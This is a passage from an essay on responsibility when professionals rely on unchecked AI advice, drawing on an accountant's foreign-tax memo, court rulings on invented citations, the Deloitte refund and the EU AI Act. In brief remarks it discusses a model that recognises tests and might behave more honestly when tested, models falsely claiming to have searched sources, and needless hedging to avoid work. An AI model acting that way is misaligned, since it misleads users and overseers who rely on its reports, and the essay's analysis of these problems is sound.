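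Better still, the software around the model could keep a log of the pages the model opened and the searches that failed. She could compare the memo with the log without knowing any foreign tax law. The log would show that the model opened Article 31, but not that the model understood it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A model that reports obstacles more carefully when it detects a test would look more honest in tests than it is in an accountant's office. OpenAI's results don't show that this happened here, and a model that behaved well only when tested would presumably have mentioned the missing files.

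### Whether caveats help

Readers may, with good reason, ignore warnings from a model that hedges constantly. Suppose 20 of 100 memos are wrong. If all 100 warn that an exemption may apply, the warning doesn't help the reader find the 20 that are wrong. If only 30 memos carry the warning and 15 of those are wrong, the chance of error is 50 percent with the warning and about 7 percent without it. A caveat is informative only if the model leaves it out when there is no particular reason for doubt. Anthropic's constitution treats needless warnings and disclaimers as a fault.

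The objection is strong against general disclaimers, which had little effect in the experiments described earlier, but weaker against specific ones. She can tell from "The rulings database would not open" what is missing and how it might be fixed. That sentence belongs at the top of the memo, beside the conclusion it affects, because she could easily miss it in a list of 12 caveats on page four.

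Another objection is that caveats protect the developer more than the user. If every memo ends by advising her to consult a qualified professional, the developer can point to that sentence after any error, but she learns nothing from it about this sale. A model could also use caveats to avoid work, for instance by listing an assumption about the client's residence that one question could have settled.

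A caveat is fairer to her if it identifies what is uncertain, what would settle it and roughly how much money depends on it. The second opening mostly does this. She still faces the cost of the adviser, but she can decide whether to pay it, pass it on to the client or decline the job before anyone loses money. The model should also have tried easy ways to resolve the doubt first, such as querying the database again or asking where the client lives.

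The most serious difficulty is that a model cannot flag an error it hasn't detected. If the exemption appears in neither its training data nor its search results, even a perfectly honest model will leave it out. Training a model to report its work truthfully would have prevented the false claim about the equation, but it would not supply a missing rule.

The model can still describe the limits of its search, which helps an expert guess what it might have missed. It can also lower its stated confidence for whole classes of question. If tests showed that 15 percent of its memos on countries with few published sources missed an exemption, a calibrated model would state lower confidence in its memo on the next such country, even if it could not name a specific exemption it might have missed. Someone who knows the law has to run those tests first.

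Suppose 20 percent of memos contain a material error, and the model has some sign of trouble in half of those cases, always reports it, and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 memos, ten are then wrong and carry a warning, and ten of the other 90 are wrong without one. The accountant is better off because an unflagged memo is wrong one time in nine instead of one time in five. If a missed error would waste ten hours, she could reasonably skip the adviser on those 90. If it would waste 100 hours, an hour of his review would still prevent an average loss of more than seven hours per memo.

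## Who is responsible when nobody could have checked

Under the dilemma's first premise, the accountant is responsible if she sends her client a memo that carried no warning and it turns out to be wrong. Courts and professional bodies broadly support that premise, but they mostly require reasonable care rather than a correct result. It is less clear what care they can expect when she had no way to find the error.

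### What courts have required of lawyers

In *Mata*, the lawyer who used ChatGPT had practised only in state courts and was researching a question of federal bankruptcy law, which he did not know. A colleague signed the document after reading it for flow and grammar, without opening any of the cases it cited. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". The main rule, Rule 11, requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances" and does not penalise a lawyer merely for getting the law wrong.

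Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. He found it partly because the colleague had made no inquiry, and because the first lawyer had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel added that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when their opponents first raised it.

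Two years later, the English High Court described a more specific duty. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment on two cases, Sharp (2025) wrote that lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of statutes and judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

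In the first case, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim and misstated the statute. She denied using AI. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that hired her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor had filed legal research done by his client, and 18 of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The High Court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. It could have started contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence.

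The law centre's position is the closest to the accountant's, because it relied on a specialist and had never routinely checked barristers' citations. The court asked the regulator to look at what the supervising solicitor did after his opponents told him the cases could not be found, and at how he satisfied himself that the barrister was competent. The court found no fault with a paralegal who had passed on messages on the solicitor's instructions.

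Sharp also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the risk by asking the tool not to answer when it is unsure. She said the critical safeguard was checking against an authoritative source. The judgment contains a small error that a citation lookup would miss. Its appendix reports that Castel fined each lawyer and the firm $5,000, but his order imposed one joint penalty.

A third ruling, from autumn 2026, had milder consequences. A senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent 2024 case three times in the record of her decision to continue prosecuting a child. According to Rose (2026), *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. The judges called this unsatisfactory. But in deciding the child's challenge, they considered only whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, and they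 rejected the criticisms of those principles. They did not indicate that they would take any action over the citation.

The barrister in *Ayinde* had also argued that her legal principles were sound, comparing the false citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The court said this missed the point. The two rulings are compatible because one concerned a lawyer's conduct and the other concerned whether a decision should stand, and how careful someone was does not settle whether their answer was right.

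Anyone who looked up the invented cases could have discovered in minutes that they did not exist, so none of these courts had to decide what duty a lawyer has when an AI leaves out something she could not have known was missing. The wording of Rule 11 suggests that she would not breach it if she had made a reasonable inquiry. But if she knows she cannot judge the AI's answer, a reasonable inquiry may have to include asking someone who can.

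### Advising outside one's competence

Guidance for English judges, which Sharp considered equally relevant to lawyers, applies more directly to the accountant's situation. It calls AI tools a "poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify independently", though they may be useful for reminding people of material they would recognise as correct. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, requires them to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them from their first day of practice. The IRS guidance described at the start has much the same effect.

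Under rules like these, the accountant would be at fault for advising on foreign tax without help from anyone who knows it. She would be at fault when she sent the memo, even if it were right. This seems fairer than blaming her for missing the exemption, because she knows she cannot read the country's law and can act on that knowledge. She could still use the memo to prepare questions for a local adviser.

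If the adviser misses the exemption too, she has probably taken reasonable care, and her client would have to seek compensation from the adviser. If the adviser was also reasonably careful, the client may have to bear the loss himself, because negligence law generally compensates people only for harm caused by carelessness. Clients bore this risk before AI, but it may grow if professionals can point to a well-regarded model as evidence that they took care.

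The competence rule also has a drawback. It treats a model that is right 98 percent of the time the same as one that is right 60 percent of the time if the user can't check either. A client who can't afford a local adviser may then get no advice, or may ask a model himself without an accountant to correct the facts.

### A client who received unchecked work

Clients usually can't see how much checking they have paid for. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it used to automate penalties for welfare recipients. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed words to a federal court judgment that did not contain them. Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report, according to a news story quoted in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after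 using AI* (Willison, 2025).

An outsider seems to have found the errors first. Emails on DEWR's website show that a welfare academic took concerns to a journalist, whose enquiry led the department to ask Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. On 27 August the department forwarded a second query, about the court quotation, which also got the judge's name wrong. Deloitte issued a corrected report in September. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the Australian firm's chief executive took responsibility for staff not following appropriate review and oversight processes.

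Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or 22 percent, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. The department said that some footnotes and references were wrong but that the substance of the review remained. It therefore benefited from having a firm to hold responsible. It got a correction and an apology, as well as a partial refund, which a language model could not have given it.

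But the client got these things only because someone who knew the research happened to read the references. If the report had cited real papers but misunderstood the penalty system, fewer readers could have noticed, and a refund would have been harder to win. The letter of apology also carries a standard notice that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability, so a client who relies on a firm's name may recover less than an error costs him.

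The accountant's client is in the same position as the department. The accountant could tell him which parts of the advice she has checked, which the local adviser has checked and which nobody has. He could then decide whether to pay for more checking before he sells, although telling him would not make the advice more accurate.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include some used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop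 the system.

The article does not yet apply, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the European Commission's current timeline, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A private client's tax memo is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the accountant would probably fall outside the article even then.

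The requirement on automation bias is unusual, because laws rarely mention a specific psychological bias. It may also achieve little, because people in the experiments described earlier still followed wrong advice after training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement would be hard to enforce. The paper also criticises the focus on providers, because a system's design and the conditions in which people use it both contribute to the bias.

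A hospital, for example, could buy a system with clear warnings and then give each doctor 30 seconds per case. The provider would have done its part, but the doctor would have no time to act on the warnings. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For someone in the accountant's position, competence matters most, because knowing that she may trust the memo too much would not tell her which exemption is missing.

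### Review that could not have caught the error

Nominal review is sign-off that an organisation requires from someone who could not have caught the error. Suppose the accountant's firm makes her sign a statement for each foreign memo saying that she has reviewed it. Of 1,000 memos, 50 omit an exemption in a law she can't read. She may catch some wrong dates, but she will sign all 1,000 statements and the 50 omissions will remain. The clients may be worse off than if nobody had signed, because they will think that someone has checked for exemptions.

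People blame whoever signed off on the work. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. She argued that blaming the pilots drew attention away from how automation had shaped their skills and their situation.

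Some people who take the blame for an automated system's mistake deserve it, and so are not in a crumple zone. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) admitted citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. It told the court that AI may have been the immediate source but that the "operative cause was human error", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. That was a fair description, because a lawyer could have looked the cases up. It would be unfair to say the same of an accountant who missed a foreign exemption she had no way to check for, unless the error was her decision to give the advice.

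In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer a complaint about accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

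The evidence on over-reliance supports much of this, but Green's conclusion is too broad to cover all professional work. The tax specialist in the earlier example catches most material errors, so her review is worth having. Whether a review is nominal depends on the reviewer, the time she has and the type of error. An organisation can find out by planting errors in a sample of documents and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 90 percent of wrong dates but no missing exemptions, the review is nominal for exemptions, and the signed statement should mention only the dates.

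A rule that requires checking doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. After the autumn 2026 ruling, the CPS pointed out that its policy already required a person to check AI output, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the case.

### What liability can change

Defenders of professional liability can accept most of these criticisms and still hold the professional responsible for the result. Castel, quoting an earlier ruling, wrote that Rule 11 gives lawyers an "incentive to stop, think and investigate more carefully". A professional who cannot check a memo can still decide whether to take the job, which model to use and whether to hire an adviser. If she faces no penalty when the memo is wrong, she has less reason to make those decisions well.

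Accountability did not clearly help the pilots described earlier. Liability may still improve decisions that people make in advance, such as hiring an adviser, more than it improves how closely they read, but only if the professional expects to bear enough of the loss.

Suppose a missed error costs 100 hours, and the other figures are those of the earlier example. If the accountant bears a share *s* of the loss and pays for the adviser's hour herself, her expected cost in minutes is:

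- without the adviser: 10 + 1,200*s*
- with the adviser: 82.6 + 360*s*

Hiring the adviser is cheaper for her only if *s*, her expected share of the loss, is more than about 9 percent. If the memo makes the client overpay tax and there is a one in 20 chance that anyone notices, her expected share is 5 percent even if she would have to repay everything, so she saves money by skipping the adviser. If the memo makes the client underpay and audits catch half of such mistakes, her share could be 50 percent, and hiring the adviser is worthwhile. Liability therefore gives her a stronger reason to guard against errors that someone is likely to discover.

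A professional may hire an expert to check the AI's work out of a sense of duty, even when nobody is likely to notice a mistake. A rule could also require her to record who checked what, so that a regulator could inspect the record without waiting for someone to discover an error.

### Other ways to assign responsibility

Some of the responsibility could go to people other than the professional. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. A lawyer can look up a citation, so the lawyer would be responsible for an invented one. If a model regularly misses an exemption, the responsibility may fall on the developer, who can test the model on thousands of questions and correct it for every user.

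Making developers liable would give them a reason to do that testing. But the developer doesn't know how large the sale is or whether the accountant entered the right purchase date. If developers had to pay for every wrong memo, they might refuse questions about small countries or add so many caveats that the memos became useless. Existing law may not cover the loss either. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate the client for unnecessary tax. A narrower rule could make developers liable for false statements about what their models did, such as a claim to have searched a database that the model never opened. Developers have more control over those statements than over whether every legal conclusion is right, and the model's log would provide evidence.

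Limits on use would prevent some errors. A profession could forbid members to pass on AI advice outside their field until someone qualified has confirmed it. Such a rule would be close to existing competence rules, and it would have protected the accountant's client for the price of an adviser's fee. But people may not know that they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports the Guardian's understanding that the Crown prosecutor's false citation came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. The barrister in *Ayinde* said that she might have used AI search summaries without realising it, though the court saw no evidence that the cases came from them.

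A third possibility is to make organisations budget for reviewers' time. A firm that expects 60 memos a week and wants an hour of specialist review for each would have to provide 60 hours or accept fewer memos. Clients could write the hours into their contracts, and a regulator could compare them with the volume of work. This would put responsibility on the managers who set the workload, and *Ayinde* already gives courts a basis for asking whether a firm's leaders have taken practical measures. But a time budget helps only if the reviewer has the right knowledge, so a longer check by the accountant would add little.

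Certification by track record is the most promising of these arrangements for work that users cannot check. An independent body could run the country-by-country tests proposed earlier and publish each model's error rate. Testing a model on share sales in 100 countries would take 30,000 questions at 300 per country, which is enough to bound the error rate in each country at about 1 percent if the model makes no errors. If local lawyers spent an hour on each question, and accountants used the model for 100,000 memos on share sales a year, the testing would take 18 minutes per memo, compared with an hour if an adviser reviewed every one.

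A professional who used a certified model within its tested range could then have a defence if the model's answer was wrong, much as the American Bar Association allows lighter verification when earlier testing supports it. She would still be responsible for the facts she entered and for using the model on a kind of sale that the tests did not cover. An insurer could also use the published error rate to price the remaining mistakes. If 1 percent of memos were wrong and each mistake caused a loss worth 100 hours of work, the premium per memo would be about the value of one hour of work, plus the insurer's costs.

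There are serious practical problems. The testers would have to repeat much of the work whenever a new model came out or a country changed its law, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. An insurer could not rely on losses averaging out, because a popular model that missed one exemption could produce thousands of claims at once. The client would be compensated only if somebody found the error. The testers could reduce that problem by checking a random sample of real memos after certification and telling every affected client when they found a fault.
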